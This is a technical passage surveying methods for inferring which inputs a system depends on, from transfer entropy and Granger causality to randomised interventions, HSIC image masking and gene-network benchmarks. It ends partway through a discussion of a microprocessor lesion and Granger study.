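T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ | past of Y and past of X)

Transfer entropy from X to Y is the conditional mutual information I(Yₜ; past of X | past of Y). The observer can also condition on the past of other recorded parts, which gives conditional transfer entropy.

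Granger causality, which comes from economics, makes the same comparison with prediction errors instead of entropies. The observer fits one linear model that predicts Y from its own past and another that also uses the past of X:

G(X→Y) = ln(mean squared error without X / mean squared error with X)

A value of 0 means that X doesn't improve the prediction. A value of 0.2 means that the error without X is about 1.2 times as large. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) notes that Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables. A Gaussian variable with variance σ² has an entropy of ½ ln(2πeσ²) nats, so the transfer entropy is half of G. For other variables, transfer entropy can also detect nonlinear relationships, and *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as a nonlinear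 version of Granger causality.

Both measures can indicate a link between two parts of a system that don't affect each other if a hidden part drives both. Suppose a hidden source emits random bits that reach X after one step and Y after two. Each bit then appears in X one step before it appears in Y, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, although X has no effect on Y. If the observer had recorded the source and conditioned on its past, the transfer entropy would be 0.

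Regular rhythms can have a similar effect even without a driver. Suppose Y repeats the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1 and an unconnected X repeats it one step later. One step of Y's past doesn't help predict its next value, because each value is followed by 0 and 1 equally often. The last values of X and Y together determine the position in the cycle, so the transfer entropy is again 1 bit. Using two steps of Y's past reduces it to 0. However, a long history can also hide real links, because a perfectly regular part is predictable from its own past whether or not anything drives it.

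A test can report a false link between two series even when their common driver is recorded. In *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains*, Shorten, Spinney and Lizier (2021) simulated a series of events and two noisy copies of it. Neither copy affected the other, so the transfer entropy between them, given the original, should have been 0. The usual method, which divides time into bins and finds a threshold by shifting the source in time, reported a link between the copies in all ten runs.

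Shifting one copy in time breaks its connection with both the original and the other copy, much as a complete shuffle does. But better shuffling alone didn't solve the problem, so the binning also contributed to it. Binning discards the exact times of the original events, and a copy can supply some of the missing detail. Shorten and colleagues instead used the intervals between events and shuffled only among moments with similar histories. This method correctly found no link between the copies and still detected the link from the original to a copy.

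They also simulated a neuron with 6, 12 or 18 known inputs and tested whether an additional source was connected to it. Activity in all the sources rose and fell together. With at least 1,000 spikes from the neuron, the binned method falsely reported a connection in all 30 runs where the additional source was unconnected. The new method kept the false-alarm rate at the chosen level and, with 10,000 spikes, could distinguish connected from unconnected sources when there were 6 or 12 other inputs. With 18 other inputs, it detected excitatory sources but missed more than half of the inhibitory ones.

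### The crab's pyloric circuit

The pyloric circuit is a small group of neurons in the nervous system of a crab's stomach. Researchers usually treat it as three units that fire in a repeating order: a pacemaker called PD, then LP, then PY. Every possible connection between the units exists except the one from PY to PD, and all five are inhibitory.

Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, analysed recordings from four crabs. In every crab, they found links from PD to LP, from LP to PY and from PY to PD, forming a ring that follows the firing order. The circuit has no connection from PY to PD, and the ring leaves out three real connections. Partial Granger causality, which is meant to remove the influence of unrecorded parts, gave the same results.

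To test whether the rhythm was responsible, Kispersky and colleagues simulated three irregularly firing neurons with the same connections. Granger causality detected four of the five real connections, narrowly missed the fifth (p = 0.06) and did not detect the one that was absent (p = 0.33). In the living circuit, PY always fires shortly before PD, so PY's activity helps predict when PD will fire, even though PD keeps its own rhythm.

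The size of the score was no more reliable than its significance. In 84 simulated pyloric circuits, Granger causality had no linear relationship with the strength of any connection. The absent connection often scored as high as the real ones, and its average score was higher in circuits with a normal rhythm (0.22) than in the others (0.15). Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, blame the mechanisms that keep a brain circuit working when its properties change. If circuits with very different connections produce the same rhythm, one can infer little about the connections from the rhythm.

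Two later studies did better. In *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity*, Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues (2013) modelled each neuron's chance of firing using its own earlier spikes and those of the other neurons. They ranked connections by estimated effect size instead of statistical significance. The absent connection ranked last in recordings from all four animals. But in the recording they analysed most closely, all six candidate connections were statistically significant, so the observer had to know roughly how many were real to choose a cutoff.

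Shorten and colleagues applied their method to simulations of the circuit and conditioned on the third unit when they tested each pair. Across nine simulations, the method missed a real connection only twice and never reported the absent one, which the binned method reported every time. The simulations included a lot of noise, which made the timing of the bursts vary. They had no hidden neurons, whereas recordings from a larger circuit would usually leave some neurons out.

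Simpler measures can also work when activity is less misleading. *Quantitative relations among causality measures with applications to nonlinear pulse-output network reconstruction* (2021) recovered the wiring of simulated networks of neurons with 100% accuracy by scoring each pair of neurons separately, without data on the other neurons. Connected and unconnected pairs had clearly different scores, unlike pairs in the pyloric circuit.

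Biologists originally worked out the pyloric wiring by removing individual cells and recording from the others. In software, an observer can test more precisely by saving the system's state, changing one stored value in a copy, and running both versions for a single step. A hidden driver or a rhythm can't produce a false link in this test, because both versions start with the same hidden values at the same point in the cycle.

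## Using information measures and interventions together

An observer who can set a system's inputs can still use entropy and mutual information. The formulas require only a collection of inputs and outputs, so they work equally well when the observer draws the inputs at random and runs the system. If the observer draws each input independently, the inputs are uncorrelated, which removes a major difficulty with recorded data.

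### Measuring information while randomising the inputs

In the XOR example, the output is Y = A XOR B, C is a copy of A that is wrong 10% of the time, and D is noise. Suppose the observer now draws all four inputs as independent fair bits in every run. The table shows how many bits each input adds for someone who knows the other three:

| Source of the data | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
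| Ordinary records | 0.469 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All four inputs drawn independently | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A's score rises to 1 because C no longer carries any information about A. The second row would be the same even if C were normally an exact copy of A, because independent draws produce all 16 combinations. Randomising C also removes the misleading 0.531 bits that C scores when nobody records A.

This works because, as Raskutti and colleagues prove, a randomised input's mutual information with the output is 0 exactly when setting it never changes the output's probabilities. Let Yˣ be the output that the box would give in a particular run if the input were set to x. The proof needs three conditions:

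- The value that the observer assigns is independent of every Yˣ.
- When the assigned value is x, the recorded output is Yˣ.
- Every value of interest has a positive probability of being assigned.

Then

P(Y | Xⱼ = x) = P(Yˣ | Xⱼ = x) = P(Yˣ) = P(Y | do(Xⱼ = x))

The first step uses the second condition, and the next step uses the first. Observing the input and setting it therefore give the same probabilities, so if one set of probabilities is the same for every x, the other is too. ∎

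A positive score for a randomised input therefore proves that the box uses it, even if the observer knows nothing about the other inputs. A score of 0 is weaker evidence that the box ignores the input, because A and B still score 0 on their own.

An audit can give different results on recorded and randomised data. Demographic parity, a common standard of fairness, requires that a protected attribute and the decisions have no mutual information. A hiring program that uses only lifting ability fails this standard if lifting ability is correlated with gender in the recorded data. If an auditor randomises the gender field and leaves the other fields alone, the mutual information between that field and the decisions falls to 0. This shows that the program doesn't use the gender field, but it doesn't measure any effect that a person's gender may have on the other fields.

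Raskutti and colleagues also describe a mistake that mutual information can reveal. Biologists switch off single genes in cells and train models to predict how the cells respond. Switching off any gene disturbs a cell, so a model can learn what all the responses have in common without learning what each gene does. Its predictions then carry information about whether a gene was switched off but not about which one. To detect this, the observer measures the mutual information between the choice of gene and the prediction, using only cases where a gene was switched off. The same check could be useful for ablations, which can also cause a general disturbance.

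The scores depend on how the observer draws the inputs. If the output is the AND of ten fair bits, each input bit on its own carries only 0.001 bits of information about the output. If each input bit equals 1 in 93% of runs, it carries 0.07 bits, because the output is then 1 about half the time. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) distinguish an input's factual influence, measured with the input's usual distribution, from its potential influence, measured with whichever distribution gives the most information. They prefer factual influence, partly because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from sparse data. An observer who only wants to know whether a box uses an input can choose the distribution that makes the effect easiest to see.

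### Masking parts of an image at random

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, use random inputs to find which parts of an image affect a classifier. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches.
2. Make many masked copies of the image. In each copy, keep or black out every patch at random, with equal probability.
3. Run the classifier on all the copies.
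4. For each patch, measure the dependence between the mask (kept or blacked out) and the classifier's output.

The measure of dependence is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It compares every pair of runs and is high if runs that agree on whether a patch was kept also tend to have similar outputs. With p runs, the estimate is

HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / (p − 1)²

where K is a table of how similar the masks for that patch are in each pair of runs, L is a table of how similar the outputs are, and H subtracts the averages. Like mutual information, HSIC is 0 exactly when the two variables are independent, provided that the similarity measures are sensitive enough. Unlike the estimators for recorded data described earlier, it needs no bins or neighbour counts.

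HSIC gives a score for every patch from a single set of runs. With 49 patches, the method based on Sobol indices needs 51 times as many runs to reach an error of the same order. But unlike a total Sobol index, the HSIC of a single patch can be 0 even if the patch matters in combination with others.

Novello and colleagues address this by also scoring pairs:

interaction of i and j = HSIC(i and j together) − HSIC(i) − HSIC(j)

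This separates the joint effect from the individual ones only with a suitable similarity measure, and they derive one for masks that keep each patch half the time. For example, suppose all four inputs in the XOR example start at 1 and masking replaces an input with 0. If two outputs count as similar only when they are equal, each input scores 0 on its own, the pair A and B scores ⅛, and every other pair scores 0. An input that determined the output by itself would score ¼. Scoring all 1,176 pairs of 49 patches requires no further runs, but an XOR of three patches would still go undetected.

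In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, compared with 8.2 for the most important single patch. Novello and colleagues chose this image as an illustration and note that many images have no significant interactions.

They tested the method on 1,000 images and four classifiers. One test blacks out the patches in order of importance and measures how quickly the classifier's score falls. With 764 runs per image, HSIC did better on this test than every other black-box method they tried. It took about 1 second per image, compared with 5.3 for Sobol indices and 8.4 for RISE, an earlier method that also uses random masks. RISE did better on the reverse test, which starts from a blank image and adds the most important patches first. Both tests use masking to evaluate a method that also relies on masking, and the masked images are off-distribution.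 The results therefore don't show how often the method identifies the patches that a classifier uses on ordinary images.

### Causal information gain

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, define a version of mutual information for someone who sets an input instead of observing it:

causal information gain = H(Y) − Σ P(X′ = x) · H(Y | do(X = x)), summing over x

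Here H(Y) is the output's usual entropy, and X′ is the distribution from which the experimenter draws the values to set.

In one example, an ice-cream shop's sales depend on the temperature and on advertising. The temperature also affects how many people wear shorts. The number of people wearing shorts carries 0.56 bits of information about sales, and advertising carries 0.41 bits, so an owner who relied on mutual information would try to change what people wear. The causal information gain is 0 for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising.

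In the XOR example, the gain is 0 for all four inputs. The measure averages over the other inputs, so it misses any dependence that an average effect misses.

Causal information gain can also be 0 when an input changes the output's average. Suppose B is 1 in 60% of runs and A is normally always 0, so Y is 1 in 60% of runs. Setting A to 1 lowers this to 40%, but Y's entropy is 0.971 bits either way, so the gain is 0. Simoes and colleagues prove that a nonzero gain establishes a causal effect, but a gain of 0 does not rule one out.

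The gain can be negative. If B is a fair bit and A normally equals B, the output is always 0 and has no entropy. Setting A independently of B makes the output 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the gain is −1 bit. The measure is therefore less suited to finding out which inputs a box uses than to choosing an input that makes the output more predictable.

### Cutting one wire

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues propose a measure that does detect A and B. They treat each input as a wire into the box. To measure a wire's strength, they cut it and feed the open end with random values that have the input's usual distribution but are independent of everything else. The strength is the relative entropy between the system's behaviour before and after the cut:

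strength of X → Y = Σ P(x, y, z) · log₂ [P(y | x, z) / Σ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)]

The outer sum is over all cases, the inner sum is over the replacement values x′, and z stands for all the other inputs.

Their example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most likely to request it. Cutting the wire corresponds to giving the same number of doses to people chosen at random, regardless of their age or whether they want the vaccine. The strength measures how much this changes the pattern of infections.

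For a noise-free box, let s be the probability in each case that the output stays the same when the input is redrawn. The input's strength is the average of −log₂ s over the cases. In the XOR example, redrawing A or B leaves Y unchanged half the time, so s = ½ in every case and each has a strength of 1 bit. Redrawing C or D never changes Y, so s = 1 and their strengths are 0. Permutation importance measured against the box's own output uses the same experiment but averages 1 − s.

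These results don't change if C is an exact copy of A. Janzing and colleagues prove that a wire's strength is the conditional mutual information plus a correction for correlations between the inputs. For A, the two parts are:

| How often C is wrong | Bits that A adds to the other inputs | Correction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.531 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.919 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 1 | 1 |

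The correction is 0 if the inputs are independent. If the replacement came only from cases that agree on all the other inputs, the measure would equal the conditional mutual information with no correction. Janzing and colleagues call this ignoring a wire rather than cutting it. Cutting a wire requires knowing what the box does with combinations that may never occur in the records, so the observer generally has to run the box.

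A strength of 0 doesn't always mean that the box ignores an input. Suppose a box outputs the majority of three inputs that are normally copies of one fair bit. Redrawing one input never changes the output, because the other two still agree, so each wire has a strength of 0. If the observer cuts two wires and feeds them independent values, the output changes in a quarter of cases and the strength of the pair is 0.415 bits. The values must be independent of each other. In an XOR box where A always equals B, feeding both wires the same new value would never change the output.

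Relative entropy is harder to interpret than a share of changed outputs. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) recommends pairing every causal measure with an easily understood question that it answers. For relative entropy, the question could be how surprising the real outputs would be, in bits, to someone who believed the wire had been cut. Inside a network, a component's measured influence also includes information it only passes on. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) therefore separates the information a component generates from the information it inherits from its inputs.

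### Can recorded information show where to intervene?

Recording the activity of every component in a network takes far fewer runs than ablating each one. If the recordings could show which ablations would have large effects, an experimenter could try those first. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues ran an early direct test of this idea in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021).

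They measure the flow of information about a variable M, called the message, through each layer of a neural network. The flow through a neuron is

flow of M through V = max I(M; V | S), taking the maximum over all sets S of other neurons in the layer

where V stands for the neuron's activation. The maximum includes the empty set, so a neuron that carries information on its own always has a positive flow. It also includes sets that reveal joint information, as in XOR. For a connection leaving the neuron, they multiply the flow by the absolute value of the connection's weight.

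If we treat the four inputs of the XOR example as a layer and Y as the message, A and B each have a flow of 1 bit, C has 0.531 bits, and D has none. An experimenter who tested the inputs in that order would start with A and B, the inputs Y depends on. Y does not depend on C despite C's flow, and one more intervention would show this. Computing the maximum becomes impractical in wide layers, because the number of sets to try for each neuron rises from four in a layer of three neurons to more than 500,000 in a layer of 20.

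Venkatesh and colleagues give two counterexamples to show that flow can't predict the effects of interventions in general:

- A neuron may carry a great deal of information about the message, but all its outgoing weights may be 0. Removing it changes nothing.
- A neuron may carry no information about the message but act as a gate for it. Suppose the next neuron outputs M + W if this is positive and 0 otherwise, where M is 0 or 1 and W is independent of M. When W is 0, the output is M, and when W is below −1, the output is always 0. Removing W changes how the output depends on M, even though W has no flow.

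They then tested whether flow predicts the effects of pruning (removing connections) in trained networks. The two messages in each network were the correct answer and a protected attribute such as sex. They measured bias by how accurately someone could guess the protected attribute from the network's output. The main experiments used networks with a single hidden layer of three neurons. For each dataset, they trained 100 of these networks from different random starting weights.

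After removing each connection in turn, they compared its flow with the resulting change in accuracy or bias. A negative correlation means that removing connections with more flow caused larger falls:

| Data and hidden layers | Accuracy, first layer tested | Bias, first layer tested | Accuracy, last layer | Bias, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, one layer of 3 neurons | −0.35 | −0.47 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
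| Census incomes, one layer of 3 | −0.77 | −0.52 | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Census incomes, two layers of 3 | −0.57 | −0.62 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), five layers of 6 | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.12 |

The relationship was clear in the early layers of the small networks and weak in their last layers. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the weakness to redundancy, because two output neurons represented the same yes/no answer and removing one connection affected only one of them. In the larger digit network, flow barely predicted the effect of removing a single connection. They suggest that no single connection matters much in a network of that size. The estimator may also have contributed, because the one they used for the digits was a quick method based on correlations that had given erratic results on the simulated data.

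Targeted pruning worked better. The researchers gradually weakened the neurons or connections with the most information about the protected attribute relative to the correct answer. On the simulated data, this lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. Weakening those with the most information about the correct answer relative to the protected attribute raised bias. On the census data, random pruning gave results between those of the two targeted methods.

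Some of the correlation for single connections could come from the weights alone, since removing a large weight has a larger effect. That can't explain the results for whole neurons, because the ranking of neurons didn't use the weights. The study therefore supports using recorded information to choose which interventions to try first, at least in very small networks. Nobody appears to have replicated the study on large networks.

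Recorded information may also help an experimenter decide whether to remove components one at a time or in groups. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, define the average vulnerability of the information that n variables carry about Y:

vulnerability = Σ I(Xⱼ;Y|X₋ⱼ) / I(X₁, …, Xₙ;Y)

It measures how many variables are essential to a typical piece of the information. For three exact copies of Y it is 0, because no single copy is essential. For an XOR of three independent fair bits it is 3, because losing any one of them destroys all the information. When the value is near 0, removing single components may therefore have little effect even if the group matters.

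If the system can't be run at all, the observer can still ablate a model of it. Lynn fitted models to recorded neurons, then removed random sets of inputs by averaging each model's predictions over the likely values of those inputs, without refitting. He then measured how much information the remaining inputs carried about the output. This kind of experiment shows how much the model relies on an input, but it can't show whether the neuron relies on it too.

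### An order of work for a limited number of runs

When runs are scarce, an observer can use information measures to choose experiments and let the experiments decide. Suppose a noise-free box has 100 yes/no inputs, the observer has some records, and the budget is 1,000 runs. A reasonable order is:

1. Search the records for two cases that differ in only one input and have different outputs. Each such pair proves a dependence without using any runs, provided that no hidden input changed between the two cases.
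2. Rank the other inputs by the information they carry about the output, alone and given one or two other inputs. Note any near-copies.
3. Run one case 20 times to check that the output doesn't vary by itself.
4. Toggle the highest-ranked inputs in a few different cases. Any change in the output confirms that the box uses the input.
5. Draw a new random case and run it. Then redraw all the unconfirmed inputs at once, keep the confirmed ones fixed, and run it again. If the output changes, a halving search finds another input that the box uses in at most seven runs. Add it to the confirmed inputs and repeat.
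6. Stop after 300 such comparisons in a row without a change.

Step 5 redraws the inputs because simultaneous flips can cancel each other out. If the observer draws fair, independent bits, 300 comparisons without a change mean every unconfirmed input probably has an influence below 2%. These comparisons take 600 runs, whereas toggling each of the 100 inputs 300 times would take 60,000. If the box uses five inputs, finding all of them by halving takes at most 35 runs, which leaves over 300 runs for the other steps. A poor ranking in step 2 wastes a few toggles but doesn't affect the conclusion.

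The tests could still miss an AND of many inputs, so the observer should also vary the proportion of inputs set to 1 from case to case and include recorded cases with rare outputs. If one input is a near-copy of another, the observer should check whether the output changes in input combinations that normally occur.

If the box is noisy and the observer can't fix the seed, the halving search becomes unreliable. It may then be better to use most of the available runs for one batch with all the inputs drawn independently, and score every input and every pair from that batch. The observer can then confirm the highest-scoring inputs with repeated toggles.

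An observer may be able to ablate components inside a network but not set them to arbitrary values. Redundancy can then hide a component's role, and a cutoff that works for some ablations may fail for others. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), a numerical threshold for when the theory holds fitted the first 14 ablation set-ups but failed on the next 25. An observer who chooses a cutoff from a few ablations should therefore reserve some runs to test it on components not used to choose it.

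## Trials on logic circuits, simulated gene networks and a microprocessor

To measure how often a method correctly identifies a system's wiring (which inputs each part uses), researchers test it on systems whose wiring is known from their construction, such as logic circuits, simulated gene networks and processors.

### Scoring a method against known wiring

The researcher compares the wires that a method reports with the true ones. True positives (TP) are real wires that the method reports, and false positives (FP) are reported wires that don't exist. False negatives (FN) are real wires that the method misses, and true negatives (TN) are absent wires that it correctly leaves out. Barman and Kwon (2017), in *A novel mutual information-based Boolean network inference method*, use three scores:

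precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

structural accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Suppose a network has ten genes and 11 wires, out of 90 possible wires from one gene to another. A method reports eight wires, and six of them are real. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 55% and its structural accuracy is 92%. A method that reported no wires would still have a structural accuracy of 88%, because most of the possible wires are absent. Bookmaker informedness avoids this problem by adding the recall to the share of absent wires that the method correctly leaves out, then subtracting 1. The first method scores 0.52, and a method that reports nothing or guesses at random scores about 0.

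Many studies also score how well the inferred network predicts the system's behaviour. Barman and Kwon's measure, dynamics accuracy, is the share of on/off values the network predicts correctly across all genes and all time steps after the first.

An inferred network can predict well and still have the wrong wiring. In the XOR example, where Y = A XOR B and C is a copy of A that is wrong 10% of the time, a method might conclude that the box computes B XOR C. Its predictions would be right 90% of the time, but its precision and recall on the wires would both be 50%. A method can also report every real wire along with several false ones, and still predict well by using a rule that ignores the false ones.

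Barman and Kwon acknowledge that different structures can produce the same dynamics. They consider the dynamics score more important because biologists ultimately want to know how cells behave. The structural scores matter more for finding out which inputs a system uses.

The two kinds of score differed widely when Barman and Kwon tested seven methods on a ten-gene network from the bacterium *E. coli*, with 11 real wires. These are four of the results:

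| Method | Real wires found, out of 11 | Dynamics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MIBNI | 7 | 0.97 |
| Best-Fit | 5 | 0.95 |
| REVEAL | 4 | 0.93 |
| CLR | 4 | 0.81 |

REVEAL missed most of the wires but correctly predicted 93% of the values. CLR, which scores genes in pairs, found the same number of wires, but its predictions were far worse.

### Boolean network methods compared

In *Review and assessment of Boolean approaches for inference of gene regulatory networks* (2022), Pušnik, Mraz and colleagues compared five methods for inferring Boolean networks, in which every gene is either on or off:

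- **REVEAL** looks for the smallest set of genes that explains a gene's next state completely.
- **Best-Fit** also searches sets of genes, but accepts the rule with the fewest errors.
- **MIBNI** picks genes that share information with the target but little with one another. It then swaps genes in and out to improve the predictions.
- **GABNI** searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates.
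- **ATEN** combines many logical rules built from AND and OR, as Shi et al. (2019), in *ATEN*, describe.

The methods generally predicted dynamics better than they recovered structure. Two years later, in *SAILoR*, Pušnik, Mraz and colleagues (2024) tested the same five methods and two newer ones, LogBTF and their own SAILoR. They took ten networks of each size (16, 32 and 64 genes) from the known gene network of *E. coli* and simulated ten time series of 56 steps for each network. The methods learned from nine of the series and predicted the tenth.

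The simulation produced continuous gene levels, which the researchers converted to on and off. This conversion makes the records inconsistent, because two moments with the same on/off pattern can have different gene levels and lead to different next states. Joining the nine series end to end added more errors, because at each of the eight joins the last state of one series seems to cause the first state of the next.

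REVEAL had the highest structural accuracy of all the methods, but its precision and recall were very low. It accepts only perfect explanations, which are rare when the records are inconsistent, so it often reported few wires. Its high structural accuracy came mostly from correctly leaving out wires that don't exist. Its dynamics accuracy was also low.

MIBNI and GABNI, by contrast, reported too many inputs to fit the data, and their structural accuracy was low. MIBNI adds inputs until its rule fits every recorded step or it reaches a limit of ten, so errors in the records probably push it towards the limit. GABNI's limit on inputs is 0.6 times the number of genes, which is 38 in a network of 64.

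SAILoR had high precision but low recall. It recovered the structure better than the other methods without losing accuracy on the dynamics, but it also had information they lacked. Pušnik and colleagues gave it the structures of the other nine networks of the same size, from which it learned, for example, how many inputs a gene usually has.

MIBNI did much better in Barman and Kwon's own trials, where it had the best precision and recall. In one set of 300 random networks, every rule was an AND or an OR, the only kinds MIBNI considers, and the data were on/off from the start. MIBNI also did best on a second set, which came from *E. coli* and whose data had to be converted to on/off, so the favourable rules can't fully explain the difference. Every method's precision and recall fell as the number of real inputs per gene rose from one to nine.

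We can learn little about XOR from these results. In the XOR example, no single AND or OR rule predicts Y correctly more than 75% of the time, so MIBNI could not represent the box even if it selected the right inputs. Pušnik and colleagues point out that LogBTF can't represent XOR either.

How the data are converted to on/off values can matter as much as the inference method. *An Evaluation of Methods for Inferring Boolean Networks from Time-Series Data* tested several combinations on four datasets and found that REVEAL and Best-Fit worked best after a version of k-means clustering, which sorts values into groups around their averages. It reports that both methods followed the trends in the data well, but REVEAL predicted the dynamics poorly in the later trial by Pušnik and colleagues. In *From prior knowledge to data-informed models*, Klemmer, Hemedan and colleagues (2026) warn that k-means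 always divides a gene's values into two groups, even if the gene has no distinct on and off states. An inference method may then look for inputs to explain random fluctuations.

*Benchmarking of Optimization Algorithms for Boolean Model Inference in Biomedicine* compares three other approaches and likewise reports a trade-off between fitting the data and preserving the wiring.

### How much single-gene perturbations help

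The Boolean trials used recorded time series. Bansal, Belcastro and colleagues (2007), in *How to infer gene networks from expression profiles*, tested whether perturbing genes one at a time makes the wiring easier to recover. They simulated random networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 genes and produced three kinds of data:

- **Global.** Each experiment perturbed every gene at once, and the network then settled into a steady state.
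- **Local.** Each experiment perturbed a single gene, a different one each time, and the network again settled.
- **Time series.** One experiment perturbed 10% of the genes, and the researchers recorded the changes that followed.

Each value includes added random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the original value. The global data resemble ordinary records in that no experiment isolates the effect of one gene, although the data are not strictly passive.

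The researchers tried four methods. ARACNE measures the mutual information between every pair of genes, then removes the weakest link in each group of three genes, since that link may only reflect an indirect effect. NIR fits linear equations and requires a record of which genes each experiment perturbed. Banjo fits a network of conditional probabilities, and clustering groups genes with similar activity. The table shows precision and recall for networks of 100 genes, ignoring the direction of each link. The results in the first two rows come from 100 experiments, and those in the last row come from 100 time points.

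| Data | ARACNE | NIR | Banjo | Clustering | Precision of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.19, 0.17 | 0.19, 0.19 | 0.70, 0.00 | 0.19, 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Local | 0.56, 0.28 | 0.97, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.00 | 0.29, 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Time series | 0.19, 0.15 | – | 0.19, 0.05 | 0.19, 0.11 | 0.19 |

With global data, ARACNE, NIR and clustering were no more precise than guessing. With the same number of local experiments, NIR found 87% of the connections, and almost all the connections it reported were real. Banjo had a precision of 0.70, but its recall rounded to zero.

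NIR was given the identity of the gene perturbed in each experiment, and the simulation used linear equations like NIR's own, which Bansal and colleagues acknowledge biases the comparison. ARACNE had neither advantage, but its precision still almost tripled. In networks of 1,000 genes, it rose from 0.02 to 0.66, and recall rose from 0.10 to 0.65. This is good evidence that the experiments themselves were more informative, at least for linear networks. The result doesn't show whether this holds for XOR, where perturbing one gene could leave the average output unchanged.

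Even perturbing a single gene doesn't reveal the wiring directly, because the change has spread to genes further along by the time the network settles. The methods still have to separate direct effects from indirect ones. Comparing a gene's response with one input switched on and off, while holding its other inputs fixed, would avoid this.

Combining methods didn't help much. In the local data, a wire reported by all four was hardly more likely to be real than a wire reported by one of them.

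### The Distributed Information Bottleneck on a ten-input circuit

In gene networks, it is hard to see why a method succeeds or fails with a particular input. In *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, Murphy and Bassett (2022) used a single logic circuit small enough to check completely, with ten yes/no inputs connected by AND, OR and XOR gates to one yes/no output.

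Their method trains a neural network to predict the output, but makes it pay for every bit of information that it uses about each input. Each input Xᵢ first passes through its own noisy channel, which produces a compressed version Uᵢ, and the network sees only the compressed versions. Training minimises

β × Σ I(Uᵢ; Xᵢ) − I(U₁, …, U₁₀; Y)

where β is the price of a bit. When β is close to 0, information is almost free and the network can use every input. As β rises, the network gives up the inputs that help its predictions least. The researchers raised β gradually and recorded how much information still came through each channel. (In practice, training uses approximations to both terms.)

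The network used all ten inputs at first, then dropped X₄ and X₅. It later used only X₃, X₆, X₈, X₉ and X₁₀ over a wide range of penalties. In the end it used X₃ alone, which passes through the fewest gates to reach the output.

To check these choices, Murphy and Bassett measured the mutual information between the output and each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets of the ten inputs. Every subset the method had chosen was the most informative of its size, and the method had found them all in one gradual increase in β.

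X₆, X₈, X₉ and X₁₀ all pass through the same XOR gate near the output. Inputs to an XOR gate are sometimes informative only in combination, but X₁₀ was informative without the other three, so the method didn't treat the four alike. The gate's other input is 1 more often than not, so the gate usually outputs the opposite of X₁₀. If that other input were 1 three-quarters of the time and independent of X₁₀, for instance, X₁₀ would carry 0.19 bits about the gate's output.

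The method should also work on the XOR example, where a greedy search that starts with no inputs fails. Keeping both A and B adds a penalty of 2β and gives 1 bit of information about the output, while keeping only one of them gives none. An ideal version would therefore discard C and D, keep A and B until β reached ½, and then drop both. A trained network might not find this solution.

All ten inputs in the circuit trial were wired to the output, so the method could not report a false wire, as it could in most real problems. The trial shows that the method can rank real inputs by how informative they are, but it does not test whether the method can reject an unused input that correlates with a used one. The results for X₄ and X₅ also show that an input can drop out early even though the circuit uses it.

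### A microprocessor running three games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a much larger system, the MOS 6502 processor, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. Other researchers had dissolved the casing of real chips in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections among its 3,510 switching transistors. The resulting simulation reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire accurately enough to run the original games.

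Jonas and Kording used three of these games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They ran each game with no player because the simulator was too slow to play on and lacked the hardware for a joystick.

In the lesion experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. They then checked whether the game got far enough to draw its first frame:

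| Games that failed to draw a frame | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

The 186 transistors whose removal stopped only one game belong to simple circuits such as adders, which any program can use. A transistor that matters for only one of the tested games may well matter for untested ones. Jonas and Kording therefore call it grossly misleading to conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors.

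The simulated chip is deterministic, so a lesion that stops a game is equivalent to a paired toggle and proves that the game's first frame depends on that transistor. It is a mistake to conclude from this that the transistor's purpose is to run that game.

The 1,565 lesions that had no effect are weaker evidence. Forcing a transistor on changes nothing if it would have been on anyway, so a transistor that has to stay on the whole time would seem irrelevant. Forcing each transistor off as well would have caught such cases. Other transistors may have had backups, or may matter only after the first frame.

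### What recordings of the chip revealed

Jonas and Kording also recorded the chip without changing anything. For the Granger analysis, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's, they averaged the switching of transistors in five regions: two parts of the decoder, which interprets instructions, and the areas containing the status bits, the registers and the accumulator. They took the other regions' activity into account when they tested each pair. Four of the results can be compared with the design:

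| Result of the Granger analysis | Known design |
|---|---|
| The decoder affects the status bits | Correct |
| The registers affect the accumulator | Correct |
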